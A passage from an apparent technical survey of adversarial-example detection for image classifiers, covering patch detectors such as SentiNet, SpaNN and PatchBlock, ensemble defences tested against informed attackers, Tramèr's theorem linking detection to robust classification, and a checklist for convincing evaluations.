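| Confidence threshold | Clean images labelled correctly without an alarm | Images with the guarantee |
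|---|---|---|
| Highest | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| Middle | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| Lowest | 78.8% | 77.6% |

Without the defence, the classifier labels 92.5% of clean images correctly. The setting that protects the most images loses about 14 points on clean ones, presumably mostly through false alarms. The middle setting seems a much better trade-off, since it protects 18 points more than the highest setting and loses under 2 points on clean images. The guarantee is a lower bound. McCoyd and colleagues suspect that many of the other images are safe too, because their calculation assumes that the attacker fully controls every label for which any part of the patch is visible.

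The method requires knowing the largest patch the attacker might use, and it runs the classifier 676 times for each CIFAR-10 image. Moving the square in bigger steps saves time on larger images, but the square must then be larger to be sure of covering the patch, so it hides more of the scene. The classifier must also be trained on partly covered images. The defence hardly worked when McCoyd and colleagues trained the classifier without them.

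Moving a grey square across the image does not help against a whole-image perturbation. The square never covers more than a small part of the noise, so the classifier may give the same wrong label at every position. All the votes would then agree, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

### Moving the suspicious region to another picture

The toaster sticker works on almost any photograph, and *SentiNet* uses this to detect it. It cuts out the part of the image that most influenced the network's label, pastes it onto other pictures, and counts how many get the same label.

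To find that part, it uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that raised the score for a given label, and keeps everything above 15% of the map's peak. The heat map may also cover ordinary objects, so the method looks for other plausible labels in separate segments of the image and removes the regions that support them, which should leave mostly the sticker.

A large harmless object could also change many labels by covering whatever is underneath. The method therefore pastes random noise in the same shape onto the same pictures and records how confident the network remains. If a region changes the label of 90 out of 100 pictures to "toaster" while the noise barely lowers the network's confidence, the region is probably an attack. If a large dog changes 60 out of 100 labels to "dog" and the noise also lowers confidence sharply, the dog is probably just covering the objects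 the network needs to see.

A one-class classifier trained only on clean images makes the final decision from these two numbers. It is a shallow detector by the definition used here, although it needs the target network to compute the two numbers.

*SentiNet* reports an average detection rate of 96.2% and a false-positive rate of 4.6% across several kinds of attack. The average covers both networks with hidden backdoors and ordinary networks attacked with patches, so it doesn't measure patch detection alone. At these rates, if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, about one alarm in 49 would be correct.

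The method depends on the patch being reusable. McCoyd and colleagues made each patch for one image and one position, so it may lose its effect when moved to another image. Covering it with a grey square would still work.

*SentiNet* also directly compares local and whole-image changes in its tests of whether an attacker can manipulate the heat map. An attacker who could change every pixel could produce a heat map that looked just like the original, while one who could change only a small region could move the heat only to places near that region. An attack confined to a patch is therefore easier to locate as well as more conspicuous. The method detects unusually influential small regions, and it fails when the attacker modifies most of the pixels.

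Brown and colleagues pointed out that the network will also classify an image as a toaster if a photograph of a real toaster covers enough of it. It is hard to say at what size a misleading object becomes an attack, and no detector can determine that.

### Thresholds and clusters in the first layer

Running a classifier hundreds of times per image is slow. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) instead looks for patches in the activations of the target network's first layer, which the network computes anyway.

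They add up the layer's activations at each position, which gives a single grid showing where the layer's filters respond strongly. They then keep only the positions above a certain share of the grid's maximum, and do so for 20 different shares from 0% to 95%. At each threshold, an algorithm called DBSCAN groups neighbouring positions into clusters. SpaNN records four numbers:

- how many positions remain
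- how many clusters they form
- the average distance between points in the same cluster
- how much that distance varies from cluster to cluster

Twenty thresholds give 80 numbers per image, and a small neural network turns these into a score.

A patch affects how these numbers change as the threshold rises. Suppose the activations in a clean image range from 2 to 10. A threshold of 50% of the maximum keeps every position at 5 or above, which may be a large part of the scene. If a patch adds an activation of 20, the same threshold keeps only positions at 10 or above, and almost nothing outside the patch remains. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that the number of remaining positions tends to fall at lower thresholds when an image contains a patch.

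No single threshold suits every collection and network, so the method uses a range. Accuracy on ImageNet with one patch rose from 93.4% with four thresholds to 96.6% with 20 and 96.9% with 50. On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, accuracy peaked at 95.7% with 20 thresholds and fell to 92.7% with 50, possibly because the small network had begun to memorise its training data.

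Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared SpaNN with several earlier detectors. Themis covers dense regions of strong activation and checks whether the network's output changes. Jedi does much the same with regions of high entropy, where pixel values vary unusually widely. NAPGuard is a deep detector, a version of the object-detection network YOLOv5 trained to detect patches as objects. The table gives accuracy on test sets in which half the images were clean, counting only patches that misled the target network. INRIA is a collection of photographs of people.

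| Images and patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one per person | 90% | 88% | 69% | 66% |
| Pascal VOC, one per object | 86% | 80% | 65% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, one | 99% | 95% | 90% | 76% |
| ImageNet, one | 97% | 98% | 89% | 70% |
| ImageNet, two | 97% | 64% | 83% | 76% |
| ImageNet, four | 97% | 58% | 80% | 89% |

SpaNN's lead over Themis on INRIA means little, because SpaNN classified only three more of the 132 photographs correctly. The test was that small because only 23% of the 288 attacks succeeded, which left 66 attacked photographs and 66 clean ones.

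The drop in Themis's accuracy on ImageNet, from 98% to 64%, is far too large to be chance. Themis assumes a single patch. With two patches, covering one leaves the other, so the network's wrong answer may not change. Because Themis relies on a change in the network's answer, it is also poor at detecting failed attacks. When a single patch on an ImageNet photograph didn't mislead the network, Themis's accuracy was 59% and SpaNN's was 96%.

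SpaNN was trained on ImageNet photographs with patches from the same attack program as the test, while NAPGuard was trained on a separate collection of patches aimed at object detectors. The NAPGuard column therefore does not prove that a small network beats a deep one. Byrd Victorica and colleagues ran a fairer test, training SpaNN on one of the patches NAPGuard had also been trained on and testing both on a patch that shows an electric guitar. SpaNN still did better in most cases, but the two were close with four patches on ImageNet.

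SpaNN is neither clearly shallow nor clearly deep. Its network has only two convolutional layers followed by two hidden layers, and it takes 80 cluster measurements as input instead of an image. Training a random forest or a support vector machine on the same 80 numbers would be a useful test of whether the small network adds anything.

### Patches that look natural

Early patches were garish, which helps people and detectors spot them, but newer ones can resemble ordinary pictures. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN for object detection on the older kind, then tested it on both that kind and a natural-looking patch made with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Both patches were meant to make an object detector overlook a person or an object. The second column of the table shows how often the attack worked, and the third shows SpaNN's accuracy whether or not it worked.

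| Images and patch | Attack succeeded | SpaNN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA, older patch | 81% | 97.6% |
| INRIA, natural-looking patch | 23% | 91.7% |
| Pascal VOC, older patch | 74% | 95.7% |
| Pascal VOC, natural-looking patch | 29% | 85.2% |

The natural-looking patch was harder to detect but also much weaker. Attackers seem to face the same trade-off with patches as with whole-image perturbations, where smaller changes are harder to detect but mislead the classifier less often. However, SpaNN never saw the natural-looking patch in training, so some of the drop in detection may be due to unfamiliarity rather than appearance.

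The GAP dataset, a larger benchmark of patch attacks, contains 25 types of patch sorted into three levels of difficulty. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used only the two harder levels, which together contain 14 types, because NAPGuard had been trained on the easiest. SpaNN did better than NAPGuard on both. NAPGuard got clearly worse from the middle level to the hardest, while SpaNN stayed about the same.

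The benchmark measures detection rates much more precisely than false-alarm rates. The middle level has 828 attacked images and 22 clean ones, and the hardest has 584 attacked and 16 clean. With 16 clean images, one false alarm adds more than 6 percentage points to the false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean images would have a 44% chance of raising no false alarms on those 16.

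SpaNN can also be trained with random numbers in place of attacked images. With 50 thresholds, this version scored 94.8% on ImageNet images with one patch, 2 points below the ordinary version. On Pascal VOC, it scored 84.9% against the older patch but 62.4% against the natural-looking one. With ten thresholds, it scored 76.4% against the natural-looking patch, but a defender who had seen only the older patch would have had no reason to choose ten.

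Even the ordinary version needs new training for each collection of images, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe as its main limitation.

### Odd shapes and the repair of attacked images

The same year, *Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg) added a repair step to this detector. If the detector raises an alarm, Saliuitl fills in the most strongly activated regions from their surroundings and checks whether the network's answer changes. It starts with a high threshold and lowers it step by step, so the filled-in area grows. For image classification, it stops when the label changes or when it would have to fill in half the picture.

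The next table shows the share of successful attacks after which Saliuitl restored the network's original label, and the share of clean images for which it replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

| Patches | ImageNet: restored | ImageNet: clean images spoiled | CIFAR-10: restored | CIFAR-10: clean images spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 89% | 0.7% | 97% | 0.1% |
| Two | 85% | 0.6% | 98% | 0.1% |
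| Four | 84% | 0.9% | 97% | 0% |
| Triangular | 51% | 6.1% | 86% | 0% |

These are recovery rates, which can be lower than detection rates because Saliuitl may detect a patch and then fail to remove it. However, they are slightly inflated, since Byrd Victorica and colleagues chose the best detection threshold separately for each row.

Triangular patches caused trouble for most of the methods that Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested. Themis restored 93% of ImageNet labels with one square patch and 44% with one triangular patch. They suspect that Saliuitl had trouble because convolutional networks use square filters. A detector's score against square patches may not hold for patches of other shapes.

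The explicit detection step is useful even if the repair is imperfect, because most images in ordinary use contain no patch, and trying to repair every image wastes time and can do harm. Jedi, which has no such step, spoiled about 10% of clean ImageNet photographs.

### A forest that compares each region with its neighbours

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) relies on a classical algorithm alone and is designed for small devices such as cameras and robots. It runs on the device's ordinary processor while the graphics processor runs the target network, and it needs no activations from that network.

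PatchBlock cuts the image into overlapping chunks and measures how much each chunk has in common with the chunks around it. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often the pixel values $x$ and $y$ occur together and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each occurs overall. Suppose two chunks contain only black and white pixels in equal numbers. If each pixel in one always matches its counterpart in the other, their mutual information is 1 bit. If the colours are unrelated, it is 0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that chunks overlapping a patch had abnormally high values.

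An isolation forest then picks out the unusual chunks. Its decision trees repeatedly divide the data, and it treats a point as an outlier if only a few cuts separate it from the rest. For example, if five chunks have values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, a random cut between the lowest and highest values has a 92.5% chance of falling between 1.3 and 5.0, which isolates the last chunk at once. Separating 1.1 from its neighbours would take at least two cuts. PatchBlock saves further time by looking for cuts that separate the data well instead of making them at random.

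In the last step, PatchBlock uses singular value decomposition to break each unusual chunk into a sum of basic patterns, then weakens the parts it flags as anomalous.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that PatchBlock recovers up to 77% of a model's accuracy under strong attacks such as the patch from Brown and colleagues, with minimal loss of accuracy on clean images. The 77% is the best case, so typical results are lower. It also measures recovered accuracy, not how often attacks are detected. PatchBlock ranks the chunks and treats a fixed share of them as outliers, so it alters some chunks in every image, including clean ones. To work as a detector, it would need an added rule for when the most unusual chunk is unusual enough to raise an alarm.

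Mutual information between neighbours also resembles the residuals used in steganalysis, which measure how well a pixel's neighbours predict its value. But steganalytic detectors compare an image with many other images, while PatchBlock compares a chunk with the rest of the same image, so it doesn't need a measure of how rough a typical photograph is. However, if an attack adds similar noise everywhere, every chunk changes in much the same way and none becomes an outlier.

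### Scores that can't be set side by side

Liu and colleagues' rich model had an accuracy of about 98% against FGSM on ImageNet, and SpaNN has about 97% against single patches. These are the best scores for each kind of attack, but they don't show that the two kinds of change are about equally easy to detect, because the two teams used different test photographs and target networks.

A more serious problem is that there is no natural way to compare the strength of a change of 2 brightness steps at every pixel with that of a 32-by-32-pixel sticker. A fair test could adjust both attacks until they fool the same network equally often, then compare detection rates on the same photographs at the same false-positive rate. None of the studies described here did this.

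Patch detectors' scores aren't all comparable with each other either. McCoyd and colleagues count images they can prove are protected, *SentiNet* counts flagged attacks, and the scores for Saliuitl and PatchBlock measure how well the network works after a repair. SpaNN's comparison with Themis and Jedi is the closest to like for like, since all three were tested at their best settings with the same patches on the same images. However, only SpaNN had trained on patches from the same collection as the test patches.

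Tests of different detectors also need different harmless images. Testing a detector of faint perturbations requires images with harmless noise, while testing a patch detector requires images with posters, logos and ordinary stickers. McCoyd and colleagues note that real road signs often have stickers and that people don't rush to remove them.

### One detector for both kinds of change

Van de Poll (2025) tested the same detector on whole-image perturbations made with PGD and local patches made with DPatch in a Utrecht University master's thesis, *Enhancing Adversarial Detection for Multi-Type Attacks through Globalized and Localized Features*. The detector has three branches.

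- The global branch is a ResNet-18, a deep network with 18 layers, which reads the whole image.
- The local branch is a convolutional network with few layers, which reads small crops of the image. A technique called self-attention weighs the crops against each other when it combines them.
- The fusion branch combines what the other two have extracted and gives the final verdict.

Researchers use "patch" both for a crop that a network reads and for a sticker that an attacker adds, so a local branch that reads crops does not necessarily detect stickers. PGD changes pixels all over the image, so nearly every crop contains some of its noise, and a network may recognise that noise in a crop as well as in the whole picture. A sticker appears in only a few crops. If a detector read ten of the 50 crops in the earlier example, chosen at random, it would miss the sticker in 80% of images, but the crops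 it read would contain whole-image noise every time.

van de Poll found that the local branch could detect attacks from small crops alone. Its overall accuracy was 81%, the same as the ResNet-18's, so a network with few layers matched a deep one. Adding self-attention helped it more than using larger crops or more of them. This is a comparison between two neural networks, though, and says nothing about support vector machines or random forests.

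Combining the two raised accuracy from 81% to 91%. All the branches already did well on patches, so most of the gain probably came from images without a patch. On this evidence, patches are easier to detect than changes to the whole image, and van de Poll concludes that whole-image attacks need further study.

In the thesis, the ResNet-18 detected patch attacks based on the area of the patch. For PGD, it relied on high-frequency patterns, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Harmless noise also contains such patterns, and the detector often misclassified it as an attack when the two looked alike. Fusion raised accuracy but didn't separate PGD images from harmless noise any more clearly in the network's internal features.

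van de Poll therefore recommends that researchers include harmless noise when they test a detector, as Craighero and colleagues did with ENAD. The thesis suggests contrastive learning as a way to improve the features. This kind of training pulls examples of the same class together in the network's internal representation and pushes different classes apart, which discourages the network from settling for a shortcut such as "noisy means adversarial".

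Some researchers try to make models resist both kinds of change without detecting either. *PBCAT* (2025) trains an object detector on images that combine small patches with faint noise over the whole picture. Against one recent attack, the trained model was 29.7% more accurate at finding objects than earlier defences, but it does not flag attacked images.

The evidence is therefore strongest that the Utrecht detector can catch both kinds of change, although it was tested on only one attack of each kind. Even so, an accuracy of 91% would be too low for most uses. If the detector were equally accurate on clean and adversarial images, it would flag 9% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one in 100 flagged images would be adversarial.

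## Does an ensemble hold against an attacker who knows it is there?

Most tests of ensembles so far, including those of van de Poll's combined detector, have used attacks that take no account of the ensemble. Defenders hope that an adaptive attacker will fail to find an image that fools every member, or will have to change the image so much that people notice. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested that hope.

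### Three ensembles against an informed attacker

He and colleagues tested three ensembles against an attacker who knew everything about the networks and the defence. They started with 100 random test images from each dataset, kept the ones that the network labelled correctly, and measured the $L_2$ size of the change that got each image past the defence.

- Feature Squeezing, one of the methods in Feldsar and colleagues' comparison, raises an alarm if the class probabilities for any two of three versions differ too much: the image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. Its inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy against oblivious attackers who used FGSM and JSMA.
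- Specialists+1, by Abbasi and Gagné, uses 21 networks on MNIST. One chooses among all ten digits. Each of the others chooses among a subset, such as the digits that a network under attack tends to confuse with a 3. Disagreement among them is a sign of an attack.
- The last ensemble uses the any-flag rule to join three detectors whose inventors never planned to combine them. Gong and colleagues' detector is a network trained on clean and adversarial images. Metzen and colleagues' network reads the target classifier's middle layers. Feinman and colleagues' detector is a kernel density estimate on the activations of its last hidden layer.

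The attacker got past all three. The table gives the average $L_2$ change, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Ensemble | Images | No defence | With the ensemble | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 | 245% |
| Feature Squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 | 181% |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 | 81% |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 60% |

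The percentages look large because the starting values are small. A change of 0.18, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is about 0.8 of one brightness step out of 255, which nobody can see. The MNIST result for Feature Squeezing is less clear. A change of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from white to black. He and colleagues call this "still very small", which seems to understate it.

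The 81% for specialists+1 may overstate the protection because the attacker aimed for a randomly chosen wrong digit. The undefended figure seems to come from an attack that accepted any wrong digit, which is easier. When the chosen digit was one that networks often confuse with the original, the average change was only 1.86.

Combining the two parts of Feature Squeezing added little. On MNIST, reducing the colours alone raised the required change to 3.86, and adding smoothing raised it by a further 23%. On CIFAR-10, the attack made a larger change to evade colour reduction alone (0.945) than to evade the full detector (0.601). The attack on colour reduction alone must have missed closer images, because an image that passes the full detector gets similar probabilities with and without colour reduction, so it would nearly always mislead the colour-reduced network too. All the distances in the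 table are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed.

### How often did one evasion serve for all?

He et al. also made images designed to evade one of the three separate detectors, and checked how many of them passed the other two.

| Images made to pass | Passed Gong | Passed Metzen | Passed Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

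The density estimate added very little, because nearly every image that evaded one of the networks also evaded it. The two networks caught about half of the images made to evade each other. He and colleagues suggest that combining the detectors helped so little because images that evaded one often evaded the others.

Transfer can't be the full explanation, because only about a fifth of the images made for the density estimate passed each network. An informed attacker doesn't need transfer, since one search can target all the detectors at once.

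These results refute the claim that combining weak defences is enough to make a strong one, but they don't show that every combination fails. The third ensemble did mix algorithms, since its density estimate is a shallow detector by the definition used here. But the density estimate reads the deep features of the target classifier, which the attacker is already manipulating, and every other member is a neural network. He and colleagues did not include a detector that reads only pixel statistics, and such a detector might impose a more independent constraint. An attacker could still evade it, since Bonnet and colleagues evaded pixel-based detectors and Lorch and colleagues attacked a combination of classical classifiers with gradients.

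### Ten detectors tested one at a time

The individual members were already known to be weak. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the ensemble study, and David Wagner had tested ten detectors earlier the same year. Three used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which data vary most), two used other statistical tests, and two blurred or randomised the input.

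Six of the ten detectors did much worse than Carlini and Wagner had expected from the published claims, even against an attacker who ignored the detector. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple images.

Gong and colleagues' detector, trained on CW images, caught 98% of new CW images on MNIST. But when the attacker took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. A similar detector by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5%, and the informed attacker needed an average change of 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the increase was below 5% for both detectors. The three-detector ensemble did better, with an increase of 60%, but the change was still invisible.

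Carlini and Wagner also found that an attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker formulates the goal of evading the detector. The most obvious formulation often failed, which made the detector look much stronger than it was. When a team reports that its own detector withstood a single adaptive attack, the attack may just have been poor.

### Is detecting any easier than classifying?

All ten detectors and all three ensembles failed, which might be a coincidence or a sign that the task is harder than it looks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that if a detector could withstand every attack, then a classifier could also exist that withstands attacks about half as large. Researchers have long tried and failed to build such a classifier.

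The proof treats the target classifier, its detectors and the rule for combining them as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The proof applies to any number of detectors of any type, including forests, support vector machines and deep networks. The system is robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within $\varepsilon$.

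Given such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives a label.

1. It passes the image to the system and uses the system's label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects the image, it searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the rejected one for an image that the system accepts, and uses that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a panda by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and the system rejects the result. The search for an accepted image within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered photograph always succeeds, because the system accepts the original. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most $\varepsilon$ from the original, since both are within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered photograph. Within $\varepsilon$ of the original, the system accepts only images that it labels correctly, so the answer is "panda".

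Halving the distance also has a parallel in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The classifier is possible in theory but would take far too much computation to run. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most 4 brightness steps, each has up to nine options, so the search covers up to about $10^{2931}$ images. A gradient search would be much faster, but for a deep network it isn't guaranteed to find an accepted image. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical robust detector without a practical robust classifier.

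Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be very surprising. Researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust, even with unlimited computing time at inference. The evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness, and the theoretical classifier built from the detector needs no more data than the detector did.

This gives a quick check on published claims. Suppose a team reports that its CIFAR-10 system is robust on 90% of images at a limit of 8 out of 255. This implies a classifier robust on 90% at a limit of 4, but the best classifiers of the time reached only about 79% without extra training data. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. None of those papers mentioned this consequence, and later tests broke many of the detectors completely.

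The relationship also works in reverse. If a classifier is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. When an attacker moves an image by $\varepsilon$ to get a wrong label, the point halfway is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both versions and still has the right label, so the detector rejects the altered image. This detector is just as slow, and it also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

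The check applies only to claims about every change within a distance, and a high AUROC against an oblivious attacker doesn't imply such a claim. The proof also adds two distances together, which doesn't work for patches because two small patches in opposite corners don't fit inside one small patch. The check therefore gives no reason to doubt the guarantee that McCoyd and colleagues proved for a single patch.

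### Giving each member different frequencies

One response to these failures is to design the members so that no small change affects all of them. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2024) does this for detectors of deepfakes, pictures that an image generator makes from scratch. Here the attacker targets the detector itself, adding a faint perturbation to a fake so that the detector accepts it as a real photograph.

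D4 converts each picture into frequencies and divides them among four networks of the same design, so that no two networks read the same frequency. It ranks the frequencies by how useful they are to an attacker and assigns them to the networks in turn, rather than in neighbouring bands, so that no network gets most of the vulnerable ones. The split works because image generators leave traces throughout the spectrum. A network could still detect fakes reasonably well from about 6% of the frequencies, but not from 6% of the pixels.

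The theorem behind D4 counts the independent directions in which a small change can fool a network. If $g$ is the gradient of the network's error, $\gamma$ is the rise in error needed for a wrong answer and $\varepsilon$ is the $L_2$ limit, that number is about

$$k = \frac{\varepsilon^2 \lVert g \rVert^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

If $n$ similar networks share no frequencies and any one of them can raise the alarm, the number of adversarial directions falls from $k$ to $k/n$. A change that fools one network doesn't affect the others' inputs, so the attacker has to divide the same total change among all of them. With $\varepsilon = 10$, $\lVert g \rVert = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, one network has 400 such directions and an ensemble of four has 100. For an $L_\infty$ limit, the number falls by a factor of $n^2$.

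The theorem is only an approximation because it treats each network as linear near the image. It also leaves 100 directions in this example, and an attacker who can compute gradients needs only one. The ensemble offers more protection against an attacker who has to search without seeing inside the networks.

Hooda and colleagues tested only that weaker kind of attacker, arguing that commercial deepfake detectors hide their networks from users. The attacker could submit up to 50,000 versions of each fake and see the detector's answers, which they estimate would cost $50 to $75. The table shows results for six such attacks on 100 fakes, and each detector's average precision without an attack.

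| Detector | Average precision, no attack | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet: three network designs | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| ARDD: three network designs | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ARDD-AT: three designs trained on attacks | 100% | 18% | 97% |
| D4 with one network | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| D4 with four networks | 93% | 0% | 28% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they used the same training and differed only in whether the frequencies were divided. Dividing them reduced the best attack's success from 93% to 28% and lowered average precision by 5 points. For fakes from two other generators, no attack succeeded on more than 15% of images.

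In D4, three copies of one network design, each with its own share of the frequencies, limited the attack to 33% success. When Hooda and colleagues used three different designs instead, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. They suggest that the ranking of frequencies, which came from only one of the designs, didn't suit the others, or that the members were no longer equally strong. They did not repeat the test with a separate ranking for each design, so it isn't clear that mixing designs is harmful in general. But D4's protection came from giving the members different information, and varying the type of network did not add to it.

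Hooda and colleagues leave tests of D4 against fully informed attackers to future work, so D4 doesn't contradict the earlier failures, in which the attacker had full knowledge. Adversarial noise may also lack the redundancy that makes D4 possible, because it doesn't come from an image generator.

### Two networks with different boundaries

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) pairs the target network with a second network and raises an alarm when their labels differ. It tests two ways to make the second network different. The first is to cut every training image into four or nine overlapping pieces and rearrange them in a fixed order, so the network can't rely on where the parts of an object lie. The second is to train a copy of the target network while holding its most influential parameters at zero.

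When the attacker did not know about the ensemble, designing the networks to differ helped most against the CW attack. The next table shows how often an attack on CIFAR-10 made both networks give the same wrong label.

| Second network | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different random start | 14.4% | 34.7% | 37.8% | 63.7% |
| Rearranged pieces | 19.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 31.9% |
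| Influential parameters removed | 13.8% | 30.6% | 34.4% | 32.7% |

False alarms make the method hard to use. With nine rearranged pieces, it caught 75% to 79% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged 26% to 31% of clean images. Those false-positive rates are also higher than the reported accuracies allow. Two networks can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so with accuracies of 92.0% and 86.6%, they can disagree on at most 21.4% of images. On MNIST the limit is 2.5%, but the reported false-positive rates are 11% to 19%. The rates also change with the attack, although clean images don't depend on it. Alam and colleagues may have used different images for the two measurements, or counted something other than ordinary clean images.

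Unlike Hooda and colleagues, Alam and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew both networks. As the attack grew stronger, this attacker never succeeded more often than the oblivious one on MNIST, but did on CIFAR-10. Alam and colleagues point out that the strongest perturbations were plainly visible, though that helps only if a person looks at the images.

This informed attack was weak. It was a version of FGSM, so it took only one step, and it weighted both networks equally. Where the changes computed from the two networks had opposite signs, they cancelled and the pixel value stayed the same. If the two networks' gradients are unrelated, that happens for about half of the values. The sizes of the example perturbations are consistent with this. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the limit of 0.02 gives an $L_2$ of 1.11, and changing half of them gives 0.78. The reported examples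 have between 0.73 and 0.80. He et al. had already warned that FGSM can fail where attacks that take many steps succeed.

### Ensembles that have no gradient

Many of the attacks described so far follow a gradient, which decision trees don't have. In *CARE* (2024), Zhang, Liu and Dong present a platform they built for testing ensembles with and without gradients. They apply it to network traffic, malware and spam, where tree-based detectors are common. One of their ensembles combines trees with deep networks.

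The table shows how often attacks on a network intrusion detector succeeded. ZOSGD estimates a gradient from the model's outputs, and HopSkipJump needs only the model's final decisions. A dash means the attack can't run on that model.

| Model | FGSM | CW | ZOSGD | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.9% | 39.8% |
| Support vector machine | 97.9% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 99.7% |
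| Random forest | – | – | 37.7% | 97.9% |
| Ensemble of deep networks | 98.5% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| Ensemble of trees | – | – | 56.4% | 99.7% |
| Ensemble of trees and deep networks | – | – | 62.5% | 96.6% |

Testing the mixed ensemble only with gradient-based attacks would reveal no weakness, but HopSkipJump defeated it almost every time. The support vector machine appears to resist CW almost completely and FGSM hardly at all, even though both attacks had the same size limit. HopSkipJump had a different kind of limit, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

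Zhang and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is the most robust of their models, but that conclusion depends on which attacks they count. JSMA and DeepFool each succeeded against logistic regression 98.4% of the time. Both attacks, like HopSkipJump, had the other kind of limit.

They then let the attacker mix several attacks and adjust the mixture to suit the target. This adaptive mixture succeeded more than half the time against all three ensembles. Training on adversarial examples stopped over 95% of the attacks used in training but generalised poorly to others. Zhang and colleagues report that training on a tuned mixture of attacks protects against several at once, including their own adaptive attack.

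These figures don't apply directly to images. A traffic record in this test has 80 features, while a photograph has over 100,000 values, so attacks without gradients need many more attempts. HopSkipJump succeeded every time against EnsembleDet within 50,000 attempts but only 3% of the time against D4 with four networks. The mixed ensemble's result still shows that lacking a gradient is not evidence that a detector is secure.

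### What a convincing test includes

Each of these studies shows a way that a test can make a detector look better than it is. A convincing test of an ensemble needs at least the following.

- It starts with a strong attack that ignores the detector, such as CW.
- The attacker then knows every member, the combining rule and the thresholds, and attacks the complete system. Zhang and colleagues call this a transparent-box attack, and reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but not its defence.
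- The attacks take many steps and try several ways of expressing the goal. If any member lacks a gradient, they include methods that don't need one.
- The testers check that the attack itself works. More steps or a larger limit should not make it less successful, and evading the whole ensemble should not appear easier than evading one member.
- An image counts as protected only if it survives every attack. If three attacks each succeed on a different 10% of images, each one alone suggests 90% protection, but only 70% of images survive all three.
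- The comparison includes the undefended classifier and the best single member, at the same false-positive rate. Without the best member, nobody can tell whether combining helped.
- The images go beyond MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner found that two detectors gave protection that disappeared on CIFAR-10.
- For whole-image perturbations, the testers halve the limit and compare the claim with the best robust classifiers, as Tramèr did.

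Surviving such a test would not prove an ensemble secure, because a better attack may defeat it later. Only a proof that covers every permitted change can rule that out.

The tests of SAEgis, the X-ray ensemble and Feldsar and colleagues' surrogates were all much easier than facing an attacker who knows the ensemble is there. Olukola and Rahimi did use informed attacks, but on an ensemble that protects network traffic, not images.

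## Do combined shallow classifiers protect detectors of edited photographs?

Most of these ensembles have not been tested against an attacker who knows every part of them, but researchers who study edited photographs have built ensembles of shallow image detectors and tested them this way. The detectors must tell whether a photograph has been resized, filtered or contrast-adjusted since it was taken. The detector is itself the target classifier, and the attacker wants it to accept an edited photograph as an original. The survey *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024) calls this kind of concealment anti-forensics.

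These edits leave only faint traces. When software enlarges a photograph, for example, it computes each new pixel from several old ones, which makes neighbouring pixels easier to predict from each other. An attacker can hide a faint trace with an equally faint change, and sometimes ordinary processing is enough. *Deepfake Media Forensics* (2024) lists compression, added noise and geometric changes among the common "laundering" attacks, which require little or no knowledge of the detector.

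### A class and a half

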